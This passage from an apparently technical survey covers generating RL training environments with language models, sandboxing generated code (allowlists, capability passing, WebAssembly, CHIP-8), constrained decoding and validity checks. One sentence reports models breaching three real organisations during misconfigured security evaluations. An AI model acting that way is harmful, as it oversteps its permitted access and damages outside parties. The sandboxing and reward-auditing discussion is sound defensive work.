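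If the code doesn't compile, the system sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix the code. If they all fail, the system drops the code and asks for a different task. The model can also revise an environment after training, and may simplify the world or change the reward if the agent fails to learn the task. A designer who approves only the first version could therefore miss the reward that the agent eventually learns from.

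The model also writes a success function, which decides whether the agent has learned the task. For "run forward", the success function might test whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward function rewards speed and leg movements that resemble running. Faldor and colleagues argue that agents are less likely to exploit the success function because they never train on it. They would have preferred to judge the agent's behaviour with a model that can interpret images, but the models they tried in 2024 weren't accurate enough.

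In the one training run that the paper describes in detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, as judged by the success functions, and the system discarded 1 task as uninteresting. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with the success functions 72.7% of the time. If the same rate held for the 22 tasks judged in that run, people would dispute about six of the results. A task wrongly counted as learned can affect later training, because the system builds harder tasks on it and new agents start from the policy that supposedly solved it.

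One class in the paper suggests how these disagreements can arise. In "Construction Site Cleanup", the robot must put bricks, metal scraps and wooden planks in the right bins. In the code, each bin is a solid box, so nothing can go inside it. The code counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the brick then touches its bin. The success function uses the same record of placed objects as the reward function, so it would accept a robot that pushed every brick against the side of a box and returned to its starting point. This class comes from a longer run without any training, so no agent could expose the mistake.

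Faldor and colleagues eventually want the system to install and modify existing simulators or write new ones, which would let the generator choose its own primitives. The designer would then have to rely on checking each environment and isolating the program from the rest of the computer.

### A narrow interface for one game

Mitsides and colleagues gave their generator much less freedom. Their system, DiCode, also writes Python, but its interface to the game Craftax lets each level set only three things.

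| Part of the level | What the generator can use | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 15 building functions | Put a furnace at row 24, column 26 |
| Rules | 12 numbers | Halve the damage that monsters do |
| Goal | Any of the game's 67 achievements | Make iron armour and enter the dungeon |

The 12 numbers adjust rules that the engine already has, and a level can change the combat formulas only through their multipliers. The generator can make zombies weaker, rarer or slower to notice the player, but according to the prompt, it can't make them fly. The engine's code also raises any number that is too low. The minimum multiplier for a monster's health, for example, is 0.01. The code sets no upper limits, so a level could still have monsters that kill the player with one blow.

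The model, an open-weight version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, describes each level in words and then writes the code in a separate step. About 60% of its programs compile and complete the agent's brief test run without crashing. The system requests 12 programs for 10 places, fills about 71% of the places on average, and uses older levels for the rest. Mitsides and colleagues don't have the model repair failed programs because they found that the benefit didn't justify the extra computing.

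The brief test shows that a program runs, but not that it matches its description. In one published level, the description requires the agent to place a crafting table and a furnace, yet the code lists both achievements as already completed. The reward function gives no reward for achievements completed in the starting state, so the agent may get no reward for two steps it still has to take.

DiCode's agents did better than agents trained by other methods. Mitsides and colleagues trained each agent for two billion steps and tested it on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. They also tried giving the generator less freedom, less information or a smaller model.

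| Version | Mean return (total reward per game) |
| --- | --- |
| Full interface | 48.55 |
| Full interface, model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Full interface, model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Generator chooses only the goals | 42.82 |
| Best baseline, trained on the ordinary game | 41.59 |
| Full interface, no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

The full interface improved on the baseline by 6.96 points, while choosing only goals improved on it by 1.23. More than four fifths of the gain depended on being able to change the starting state and the rules. The experiment removed both abilities together, so it's unclear which mattered more. One sequence of levels suggests why the starting state helps. In an early level, the goal was iron armour, and the agent was given the iron, the coal, a crafting table and a furnace. A later level had the same goal,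 but the agent had to find the iron and coal and build the table and furnace itself. A generator limited to choosing goals could have set the armour as a goal, but couldn't have provided the materials.

The version in the last row of the table gave the generator all the same functions but no information about the agent's progress, and the results were no better than the baseline. The wider interface helped only when the generator could adapt levels to the agent.

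Allowing environments to be written as general-purpose code also makes runs slower. On the same hardware, DiCode needed about 32 hours for a run that took the baseline about 9. Compiling took 14.4 of DiCode's hours, because every new program changes the instructions that the graphics processor has to run. A new Kinetix level changes only the numbers the engine works with, so the engine doesn't need to be recompiled.

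A designer who adopts this approach also has to build an interface for each new engine. Mitsides and colleagues advise making it expressive enough to reshape the environment but small enough that the model's programs compile reliably. They don't present the small size as a security measure. The prompt tells the model to use the functions exactly as given and not to invent new ones, but the model could still write a program that calls something outside the interface and passes the test run. A designer who wants a firm limit therefore needs a way to enforce it.

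### Allowlists for imports and syntax trees

A Python program gets many of its abilities by importing modules, which are collections of ready-made code. The simplest allowlist is a list of the modules that generated code may import. A checker reads each import statement and rejects the program if any module is not on the list.

Checking imports isn't enough, because some of Python's features are always available. The function `open`, for example, can read or write a file without any import. The checker can therefore examine the program's *syntax tree*, which represents each import, function call, calculation and number as a separate node. Without running the program, it checks every node and refuses the program if it finds a kind of node or a function that the designer hasn't approved.

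A list of approved functions is safer than a list of banned ones, because the checker rejects a dangerous function even if the designer never thought of it. But the checker also rejects harmless functions the designer forgot to approve.

The example below is a much shorter version of the construction-site class, with simpler helper functions. It also has two deliberate changes. Line 1 is new, and line 12 gives the robot a point for hitting the bulldozer, whereas the original takes one away.

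```
 1  import shutil
 2  import numpy as np
 3  from oped.envs.r2d2.base import R2D2Env
 4
 5  class Env(R2D2Env):
 6      def __init__(self):
 7          super().__init__()
 8          self.bulldozer = self.create_box(size=[1.0, 0.5, 0.5], position=[-2.5, 0.0, 0.25])
 9
10      def get_task_rewards(self, action):
11          hit = self.touching(self.robot, self.bulldozer)
12          return {"collision": 1.0 if hit else 0.0}
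```

Suppose the designer approves the mathematics module `numpy`, the robot's base class, and functions for creating boxes and detecting contact. The designer also allows ordinary Python features such as numbers, lists, assignments and `if` expressions.

| Line | What the line does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Imports a module for copying and deleting files | Refused |
| 2 and 3 | Import the mathematics module and the robot's base class | Accepted |
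| 8 | Places a box that represents the bulldozer | Accepted |
| 11 | Tests whether the robot is touching the bulldozer | Accepted |
| 12 | Pays the robot one point if it is | Accepted |

The checker rejects the program because of line 1, which the class never uses. If the generator deletes that line, the checker will accept the rest, including the reward for ramming the bulldozer.

The original class uses −1 where this version uses 1, so their syntax trees differ only by a minus sign. An allowlist that permits penalties for collisions will also permit rewards for them, unless the designer adds a rule about signs.

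The change could easily dominate what the agent learns. In the full class, the robot can earn 165 points by picking up and placing all 15 pieces of debris, not counting the bonus for finishing. If it instead earned a point for every step in contact with the bulldozer, it could collect 600 points in the ten minutes allowed, even at one step per second. Staying next to a bulldozer is also much easier to learn than sorting debris.

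Allowlists can also fail to keep out forbidden code, since programmers have repeatedly found ways around filters that read source code. A designer should therefore also limit what the program can do when it runs. Poor isolation can affect people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

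### Passing code only the objects it may use

An allowlist check detects things that a program shouldn't mention. *Capability passing* instead starts with a program that has no access to anything outside itself, and gives it only the objects it needs. Each object is a capability, because having it lets the program use that object's functions. The program can't open files unless it is given an object that can open them.

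For the construction site, the host program that runs the environment could pass the generated code a `world` object whose functions only place boxes. The designer wouldn't have to anticipate every way the code might try to open a file, because `world` has no function for doing so.

The host can also give each part of the class a different object. The function that builds the site needs to place boxes. The function that runs at every step moves the bulldozer and the excavator, but doesn't need to move the bricks. The reward function needs to read positions and contacts without changing them. If the host enforces these differences, the reward function can't help the robot by moving a brick into place.

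An approved function can enforce its own limits. DiCode's interface allows a level to start with at most three monsters that fight at close range, two that shoot and three peaceful creatures. Similarly, `place_box` could cap the number of boxes at 49. A function can enforce such limits reliably because it receives the actual numbers when the program runs, whereas an allowlist check examines only the program's text.

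The two systems described above give their programs more access than this approach calls for. The construction-site class can access the simulator itself, although it mostly needs to place boxes, move them and detect contact. DiCode's levels import the building functions directly. With a small change, the host could instead create the builder and pass it to the level.

Capability passing needs a language or system that stops code from reaching objects it wasn't given. Ordinary Python doesn't guarantee this, so a designer who wants to keep Python has to put a stronger barrier around the whole program.

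### Running code in a small virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own memory and set of instructions. A program inside it can do only what those instructions allow, apart from anything the host provides.

WebAssembly is a widely used example, designed for web browsers but also run outside them. A WebAssembly program can read and write the memory that the host gives it, but it has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. It can call an outside function only if the host supplies that function, which provides the firm boundary that capability passing needs. The designer of the construction site could supply only the functions for placing boxes and detecting contact. The generator can write Python instead of a new language, because a Python interpreter can run inside WebAssembly.

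Some WebAssembly engines also let the host limit how many instructions a program runs. This stops infinite loops, which an allowlist can miss because they can consist entirely of approved code. The protection still depends on the virtual machine having no serious bugs and on the designer choosing the outside functions carefully, since a program can delete files if the host supplies a function that does so.

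A very small virtual machine can run a whole set of games. *OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2026) adapts CHIP-8, a virtual machine from the 1970s, for reinforcement learning. CHIP-8 has 35 instructions, 4 kilobytes of memory, 16 keys and a black-and-white screen of 64 by 32 pixels. Programs start after the first 512 bytes, which leaves 3,584 bytes for the game and its data. The instructions can calculate, draw, read the keys and set timers, but they can't open files.

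These limits still allow versions of Tetris, Pong and Pac-Man, and they make the games fast to run. Radji and colleagues ran 8,192 copies of Pong at once on one consumer graphics card, for a total of about 350,000 steps per second.

Radji and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, write a new game. The prompt included CHIP-8 manuals, a complete example and a description of a game in which the player moves a crosshair and shoots targets. Compiler errors went back to the model until the code compiled. They then asked for two harder versions, one with a time limit and one with both a time limit and moving targets. After five million training steps, agents scored 10 on the first version, 9 on the second and 8 on the third. The paper presents this single game as a proof of concept.

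The first version of the game ends with a deliberate endless loop. In an ordinary Python environment, such a loop could stop the whole training run. Here, the engine runs only a small batch of the game's instructions for each action the agent takes, so the game stays on its final screen and the rest of the system keeps running.

CHIP-8 has no built-in rewards, so the system also generates two Python functions that run outside the virtual machine. One reads the score from the game's registers (small storage slots for numbers), and the other checks whether the game is over. A designer who relies on CHIP-8 to isolate generated code would need to restrict these functions separately.

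They can also be wrong about a game that works. Radji and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now long-outdated model, the code of 21 existing games and asked it to write both functions for each. Its score function matched the researchers' in 57% of games, and its function for ending the game matched in 19%. In Pong, a single register holds both players' scores, so 23 means that the agent has 2 points and its opponent has 3. The correct function subtracts the second digit from the first. The model's function returned the whole number, so when the opponent scored, the agent's apparent score rose from 23 to 24.

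A designer can avoid generating these functions. All three versions of the shooting game store the score in one agreed register and the end-of-game signal in another. A person could write the two Python functions once, check them and use them for every game that follows this convention. The generated code would then stay entirely inside the virtual machine.

### Approved functions and unwanted rewards

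All these methods limit a program's effects on the computer, but not what the environment means or what it teaches the agent. A program can reward the wrong thing while using only its approved interface.

None of these methods would remove the reward for ramming the bulldozer. The allowlist accepts the reward code once the file import is removed. Capability passing doesn't prevent the reward either, because the code needs to detect contact to penalise collisions and can use the same information to reward them. Moving the class into WebAssembly would protect the computer's files but leave the reward unchanged.

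The same is true of the CHIP-8 game. The picture of the target takes up eight bytes. If the generator changed those bytes to draw a small person, the virtual machine would run the game as before, and the agent would earn its points by shooting people.

A designer could make the interface stricter about rewards by having the host keep the score and offer a function, `penalise_collision`, that always subtracts a point. The generated code could not add points for a collision. This would also exclude legitimate tasks in which the robot is supposed to hit something, such as knocking down an old wall.

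DiCode goes further by keeping the reward formula outside the generated code. Each level's goal must come from the game's 67 achievements, so the code can't add a reward for some new kind of damage. But the designer still has to examine the achievements. One is eating a cow, which requires killing it. Mitsides and colleagues make this part of the goal in one of their four hand-written starting levels, with three cows placed near the player.

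A designer who didn't want agents to learn to kill peaceful animals could remove the achievement for doing so, which would help but wouldn't be enough. Through the interface, a level can also make the player hungry faster and set what food is nearby. If cows were the only food within reach, the agent would still have to kill them to survive and earn its other rewards.

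## Enforcing a grammar or type system during generation

In the construction-site example, an allowlist rejected a whole program because of one import on its first line. A decoder that enforced the same list during generation would block `shutil` and let the model write something else instead. Constrained decoding can enforce any rule that a program can check on unfinished text, such as a task grammar, the syntax of a domain-specific language or the type system of a general-purpose language.

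### The decoding loop

At each step, a language model reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary decoding draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end token. The constrained version, as set out by Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, adds a test to each draw:

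1. Start with an empty text or a fixed opening, such as the first line of a function.
2. Get the model's probability for every possible next token.
3. Draw a token.
4. For an ordinary token, test whether any continuation could turn the text plus this token into a valid program. For the end token, test whether the text is already a valid program.
5. If the test fails, set the token's probability to zero, rescale the others so that they add up to 1, and return to step 3.
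6. If the test succeeds, add the token and return to step 2, or stop if it was the end token.

Suppose the generator is writing a goal in the bridge grammar and has reached `and(at(crate1, far_bank), holds(`. The model gives `bridge` a probability of 0.6, `robot` 0.3 and `bystander` 0.1. The decoder draws `bridge`, but the first argument of `holds` must be a Body and `bridge` isn't one, so no continuation can be valid. The decoder excludes `bridge`, rescales `robot` to 0.75 and `bystander` to 0.25, and draws again.

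The decoder accepts a token only if the resulting text can still lead to a valid program, and it accepts the end token only when the program is complete. Any text that finishes is therefore valid, but nothing forces the model to finish. It could keep writing `not(not(not(` until it hits the length limit.

The test in step 4 is harder than checking a finished program, because an ordinary compiler reports an error for nearly any half-written program, whether or not the model could still complete it. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which reads unfinished text and lists the tokens that could come next. The decoder can then mask (block) all the others before drawing one. Mündler and colleagues instead test only the tokens the decoder draws. In a run with their smallest model, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4%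 of the time. When they tested the entire vocabulary at every step, every exercise exceeded the five-minute limit.

Tokens don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. A token may contain only part of a name, or both a closing bracket and a comma. A decoder that doesn't account for this can force the model to build its text from unusual tokens, which *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found can significantly reduce accuracy. Mündler and colleagues avoid the mismatch by checking each token character by character.

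The decoder also needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide in full. Some services can enforce a JSON format themselves, which would be enough for the settings forms in EnvGen but not for a Python environment.

### What types add to a grammar

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of the surrounding symbols. It can catch a missing bracket or a misplaced comma. It can even enforce the types in the bridge grammar, because the designer fixed all the names in advance. For example, a rule can restrict a Body to either `robot` or `bystander`.

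Programs in a general-purpose language declare their own names, and a context-free grammar can't keep track of them. It can't check whether a program has declared `bulldozer`, or whether that name refers to a box or a number.

Mündler and colleagues illustrate this with TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In their example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text.

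| Next piece | Grammar alone | Grammar and types | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `;` | Blocks it | Block it | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allows it | Block it | The program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | Allows it | Block it | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows it | Block it | `parseInt` would receive a number instead of text |
| `.toString()` | Allows it | Allow it | This turns the number into text |

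The decoder enforces types with a *prefix automaton*. An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves from state to state. Each state records the current position in the program's structure, the names declared so far, and the type the surrounding code requires. In a prefix automaton, every reachable state has some route to a valid finished program, so the decoder accepts a token if its characters lead to at least one state.

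To guarantee this property, the automaton has to determine whether a half-written expression can still end up with the right type. If the code needs text, the automaton can't reject `num` for being a number, because `.toString()` would convert it to text. It searches a graph in which the points are types and the arrows are operations. The operation `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text".

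Such chains can go on forever, so the search skips complicated types that are unlikely to help. The decoder therefore blocks some valid programs, which makes it incomplete, but it remains sound.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on two standard sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, enforcing types removed 74.8% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect enforcement of syntax alone would have removed 9.0% and 4.8%.

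The share of solutions that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% of its previous value. Most solutions already compiled, so few could benefit from the decoder. The median time per exercise rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

Most of the remaining compilation errors came from incomplete programs. In one, the decoder stopped CodeLlama 34B from using `.sort` on a number. The model generated `.toString` instead, then kept adding operations to the same expression until it reached its output limit.

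A type rule can also make a model write code it would otherwise have left out. One model wrote a function that could end without returning a value. The decoder prevented it from closing the function, so the model added `return 1`, which happened to be a sensible answer. The same rule could make a model complete an unfinished reward function, and any number would satisfy the type.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

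Suppose the generator is writing another goal for the bridge world, and its first token is either A, which opens `near(robot, ...)`, or B, which opens `at(crate1, ...)`. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. After A, it nearly always continues with `ladder`, which isn't in the grammar, so only 1% of its continuations are valid. After B, all its continuations are valid.

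In 1,000 unrestricted attempts, about 900 goals would begin with A, of which 9 would be valid. The other 100 would begin with B and all be valid. If the designer kept only the valid goals, 9 out of 109 would begin with A:

P(A | valid) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8.3%

With masking, the decoder picks A 90% of the time. It blocks neither A nor B, because each has at least one valid continuation. It blocks `ladder` at the next step, when it can no longer go back and choose B.

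The decoder then has to choose among continuations to which the model gave very low probability. Suppose the valid 1% consists of 0.8% for the crates and 0.2% for the bystander. Rescaling turns these into 80% and 20%. The goal `near(robot, bystander)` would then make up 18% of the masked output. Without the mask, the model would write it only 0.18% of the time, and it would make up only 1.7% of the valid goals. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same amplification of low-probability text and attributes it to committing to an opening whose likely continuations are errors.

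The mask keeps out everything the grammar excludes, but it can also make a goal common that would be rare without it. A designer therefore can't use samples generated without the mask to judge how often the generator will produce a given kind of environment with it.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show this happening in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only `00000` and any five-digit string beginning with 1, and the share fell to 30%. Whenever the model began with 0, the only string it could write was `00000`.

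### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues propose a stricter goal, *grammar-aligned decoding*, in which every output must be valid and the valid outputs must keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. *AdapTrack* (2025) writes the second condition as P(s | c) / P(s′ | c) = P(s) / P(s′), where s and s′ are any two valid texts and c is the constraint. If the model gives one valid text twice the probability of another, the decoder should produce it twice as often.

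To achieve this one token at a time, the decoder needs the probability that the model will finish validly after each possible token, which Park and colleagues call *expected future grammaticality*. The decoder multiplies each token's ordinary probability by this number and then rescales. In the bridge example, A gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which gives the correct 8.3% for A. Masking in effect uses 1 for every token that has any valid continuation.

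Calculating the number exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with masking's assumption and corrects it as it generates outputs. The first time it generates a goal beginning with A, it records that the grammar blocked 99% of the probability at the next step. It then lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, so its chance of picking A on the next attempt falls to 8.3%.

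Real grammars block text at many different points, so the estimates improve more slowly. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become exact, but on some problems they had barely improved after 2,000 samples. ASAp's effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem, 1,588 of its samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, ASAp had 69 correct samples and masking had 363, because masking happened to favour the most likely answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp as inefficient in practice because it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

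Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learn the correction once for each grammar and model. They collect 1,000 unrestricted outputs and record the parser's state at every token, along with whether the finished output was valid. From this data, a small predictor learns to estimate the chance of a valid finish given the parser's state and the next token. On average, this method brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp could take 20 times as long. The tests used formulas for bit operations and database queries.

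Another approach is to train the model to produce better valid outputs. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) has the model generate several valid outputs for each input and rewards it for the better ones. One part of the reward measures the output's probability under the original model. The other measures how well the original model can reconstruct the input from the output, which discourages vague outputs that would suit any input. Ordinary masked decoding scored 9.8 points higher on average with the trained models than with the original ones, across tasks that involved translating English into written signs, classifying documents and finding names in text. In an environment generator, the second part of the reward would favour code from which a model could recover the task description, which might help with levels whose code doesn't match their description.

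These corrections restore the model's probabilities, which may not match the designer's preferences. A corrected decoder would still write `near(robot, bystander)` 1.7% of the time in the bridge example, and if the model gave that goal a high probability, the decoder would write it often.

### Two opposite results from one decoder

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested Mündler and colleagues' decoder with the same six models. They used three temperatures (settings for how random the model's choices are) and ran each configuration ten times. The models solved more exercises without the decoder in all 24 combinations of model, temperature and benchmark, and significantly more in 22 of them. The two studies' results for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, for example, are far apart.

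| When the decoder applied constraints | Temperature | Solved without constraints | Solved with constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only after a program failed to compile | 1 | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| From the first token of every program | 1 | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| From the first token of every program | 0.1 | 82.3% | 72.3% |

The first row comes from Mündler and colleagues. Their decoder supports only part of TypeScript, so they imitated full support by letting the model write freely first, then using the decoder to redo only the programs that didn't compile. Those programs couldn't pass any tests, so redoing them couldn't lower the score. They didn't give the unconstrained models a second attempt at the same failures, so it's unclear how much a plain retry would have raised the score.

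Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, including those that would have been valid anyway. This mattered because the decoder rejects a lot of valid code. Of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled, the decoder's type checker would have rejected 982 (23%).

One of these programs counts palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. It calls a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the decoder doesn't. With the decoder on, the model wrote `is`, but the decoder blocked the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but no longer counted palindromes.

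An allowlist enforced during decoding could fail in the same way. If the decoder blocks a function that would measure the robot's distance from the bystander, the model may call an approved function with a similar name. The environment would run, but its reward would measure something other than that distance. If a checker instead rejected the finished program for calling the unapproved function, the problem would at least be visible.

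Faults in the decoder explain part of the gap. At the lower temperature, 3.5% of Qwen's constrained programs ran out of time or space, and others failed because the type checker crashed. Excluding the programs that ran out of time or space, 0.69% of the constrained output was still invalid. A flawless implementation would have prevented this.

Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models to suit the decoder by rewarding them for programs that its type checker accepted. On HumanEval, Qwen's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but it still scored higher without constraints, at 82.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the two scores became nearly equal, at 32.1% with constraints and 32.8% without, mainly because the unconstrained score had fallen from 35.7%. That drop may have occurred because the reward did not depend on whether a program solved the exercise. The training exercises came from the same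 benchmarks as the test exercises, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

### The cost of blocking a habit

To test whether the grammar's incompleteness was the cause, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a format for settings files with syntax simple enough for a grammar to cover completely. They compared the complete grammar with versions that omitted part of the syntax. One version only banned the optional space before an equals sign. The figures below are the share of documents that exactly matched the reference answer.

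| Model | No constraints | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar raised the smallest model's score by 54% of its original value and the middle model's by 2.5%. The largest model made almost no syntax errors without it, so there was little to fix. The newest models will probably also gain little from syntax enforcement in formats they know well.

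Banning the space cut the largest model's score by 97%. Nearly all of its failures were documents it didn't finish within the limits of 60 seconds and 512 tokens. Banning comments, or a shorthand for nested settings, had almost no effect on any model. Since the space carries no information and comments can contain any text, a ban's effect on the score can depend more on how the model usually writes than on how much content the ban removes.

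This is awkward for an environment designer, whose grammar is meant to be narrower than the language the model knows. Even a grammar that admits every permitted environment may block the model's usual way of writing one, so it makes sense to keep the grammar's spelling and layout close to ordinary code and to accept optional spaces. The designer can also let the model write freely first and use the constrained decoder only if the result fails their own checker.

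None of these experiments generated training environments, so their results may not carry over. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short, self-contained functions, whereas OMNI-EPIC's environments are Python classes. Biagiola and colleagues note that the TypeScript decoder can't handle classes that a program defines for itself. Tanaka and Simo-Serra's work on Ludii files, in which a parser guides the model's revisions, is closer to what an environment designer needs.

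### Prompting, rejection and repair

A designer can also try to get well-formed environments without changing the decoder.

| Method | Guarantee of form | Effect on the model's choices | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the grammar in the prompt | None | Makes valid text more likely | A longer prompt |
| Generate, then reject | Covers everything the checker accepts | Keeps the relative probabilities of valid texts | Many attempts if valid text is rare |
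| Repair from error messages | Covers the final version if a checker accepts it | Favours whatever removes the error | More calls to the model |
| Constrained decoding | Covers everything that finishes | Can distort them badly | Building the test for unfinished text |

A prompt doesn't guarantee anything, but it can make the other methods work better. Tuccio and colleagues note that masking is especially damaging when the prompt is underspecified. In the bridge example, suppose that listing the available objects in the prompt raises the share of valid continuations after A from 1% to 90%. The correct probability of A is then 0.81 / 0.91, or 89%, very close to the 90% that masking gives.

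Rejection produces exactly the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding aims for, because it samples from the model's unaltered probabilities and discards invalid texts. In the original bridge example, each attempt has a 10.9% chance of producing a valid goal, so rejection would take about nine attempts on average. A designer who stopped after 20 attempts would have about a 10% chance of having no valid goal. In DiCode, where about 60% of programs compile and run, rejection takes fewer than two attempts on average. Rejection becomes impractical when the grammar is strict and the text is long, because almost every attempt fails.

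Repair works well with a capable model. Mündler and colleagues collected the 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile and gave each model the code and the compiler's error message. Without constraints, Qwen2.5 32B produced a version that compiled in 256 cases, while Gemma 2 2B did so in about a third. Type-constrained decoding raised Qwen's total to 279. Rejection and repair need only the model's finished text, so they also work with commercial services that don't reveal token probabilities.

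Each of these methods guarantees only that the output follows the rule the decoder or checker tests. In the construction-site class, a grammar could force the reward for hitting the bulldozer to be negative, but if the generator puts a brick behind the bulldozer, the robot may still earn the most reward by ramming the bulldozer out of the way.

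## Checking environments after they are generated

A validity checker can run the finished construction-site environment and measure what the robot gains by ramming the bulldozer. Running an environment takes more resources than reading its text, and asking a person takes more still. A designer can therefore start with the checks that need the fewest resources and apply the others only to environments that pass.

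### Seven checks, from cheapest to dearest

The examples in the last column come from the bridge world.

| Check | Catches | Misses | A wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parse and type check | Broken syntax, missing functions | Anything about behaviour | Rejects a valid level because the checker supports only part of the language |
| Limits on time and memory | Endless loops | Fast programs with the wrong rules | Rejects a wide river that takes slightly too long to build |
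| Short test run | Crashes, states with no legal action | Faults that the run doesn't reach | Accepts a level that crashes when the robot steps onto the far bank |
| Search for a solution | Goals out of reach | Solutions that depend on a bug | Rejects a crossing that needs more steps than the search allows |
| Trivial policies | Reward for standing still or moving at random | Shortcuts that take some skill | Rejects a level in which the robot should refuse to cross |
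| Reward audit | A reward that doesn't match the stated task | Shortcuts that the auditor doesn't find | Calls an unusual but honest crossing a cheat |
| Human review of a sample | Ambiguous instructions, boxes that represent people | Faults outside the sample | Accepts a level because the robot in the recording never found the shortcut |

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) compares several ways of checking 500 websites that a language model generated for training web agents. It counts a task as feasible if it could be completed in a limited number of actions.

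| Checking method | Feasible tasks | Minutes per website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.6% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 0.5 |
| One language model | 70.4% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five model outputs | 79.6% | 35 |
| Rules, specialised model checkers and repair | 94.8% | 18 |

Fixed rules take little compute and find broken links and invalid database entries, but they miss most impossible tasks. The figure for the full system is somewhat inflated because the system uses the same feasibility test to decide when to stop repairing. However, people also completed 91.4% of the tasks on its websites, compared with 36.9% on the unchecked ones.

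Resource limits are easy to enforce but somewhat arbitrary. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), which chains short reasoning problems into longer ones, discards any program that raises an error, runs for more than two seconds, returns nothing or needs more than 400 steps. The step limit is meant to reflect a reasonable effort for a human solver, so it also excludes longer problems that work.

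### What a short test run misses

In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had language models turn descriptions of card and board games into Python programs, then checked each program in four stages. The results below are GPT-4o's average scores on seven games.

| Stage | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the code for missing functions and wrong types | 98.4% |
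| Playing 100 random games | 84.6% |
| Replaying about five scenarios per game | 33.8% |
| Testing whether reconstructed histories match what a player saw | 14.0% |

GPT-4o is an old model, but the drop from one stage to the next shows how little the simple checks establish. A version of chess with the wrong rule for knights would pass the random games, because they test only properties that every game should have. For example, the same move in the same position should lead to the same result, and a player should have a legal move until the game ends.

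The scenarios test the game's rules with examples such as a winning position or an illegal move. A language model writes them from the game's description, and Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may be wrong. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) derives its tests from recorded games instead. These tests are more reliable, but a newly generated environment has no recordings to derive them from.

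Random play also misses rules that rarely come up. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives the chance of missing a rule as (1 − r)^N, where r is the chance that one random run triggers the rule and N is the number of runs. If a randomly moving robot reaches the far bank once in 1,000 attempts, 100 test runs will miss a fault there about 90% of the time. DiCode's test run uses the agent being trained, which should get further than a random robot.

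In one of Aguilar Martín's games, a tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. When the description left out this rule, the language model's program left it out too. The program could still score 100% on the test if the rule didn't come up in the sampled games. A planner using a hand-built equivalent of this program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the correct rules, while a planner with the correct rules scored 49.5%.

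A more skilful test player can find faults that random play misses. Aguilar Martín also built a small hidden-information game with a deliberate fault in the part that works out what a player can't see. The faulty version passed a test of 2,000 random games, then lost every game against a correct version. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

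### Solvable, hard or broken

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) checks small mazes by exhaustive search, capped at 500,000 states. It also removes each mechanism, such as a door, and tests whether the maze is still solvable, which would mean the mechanism is unnecessary. Another test confirms that no single distractor can make the maze unsolvable.

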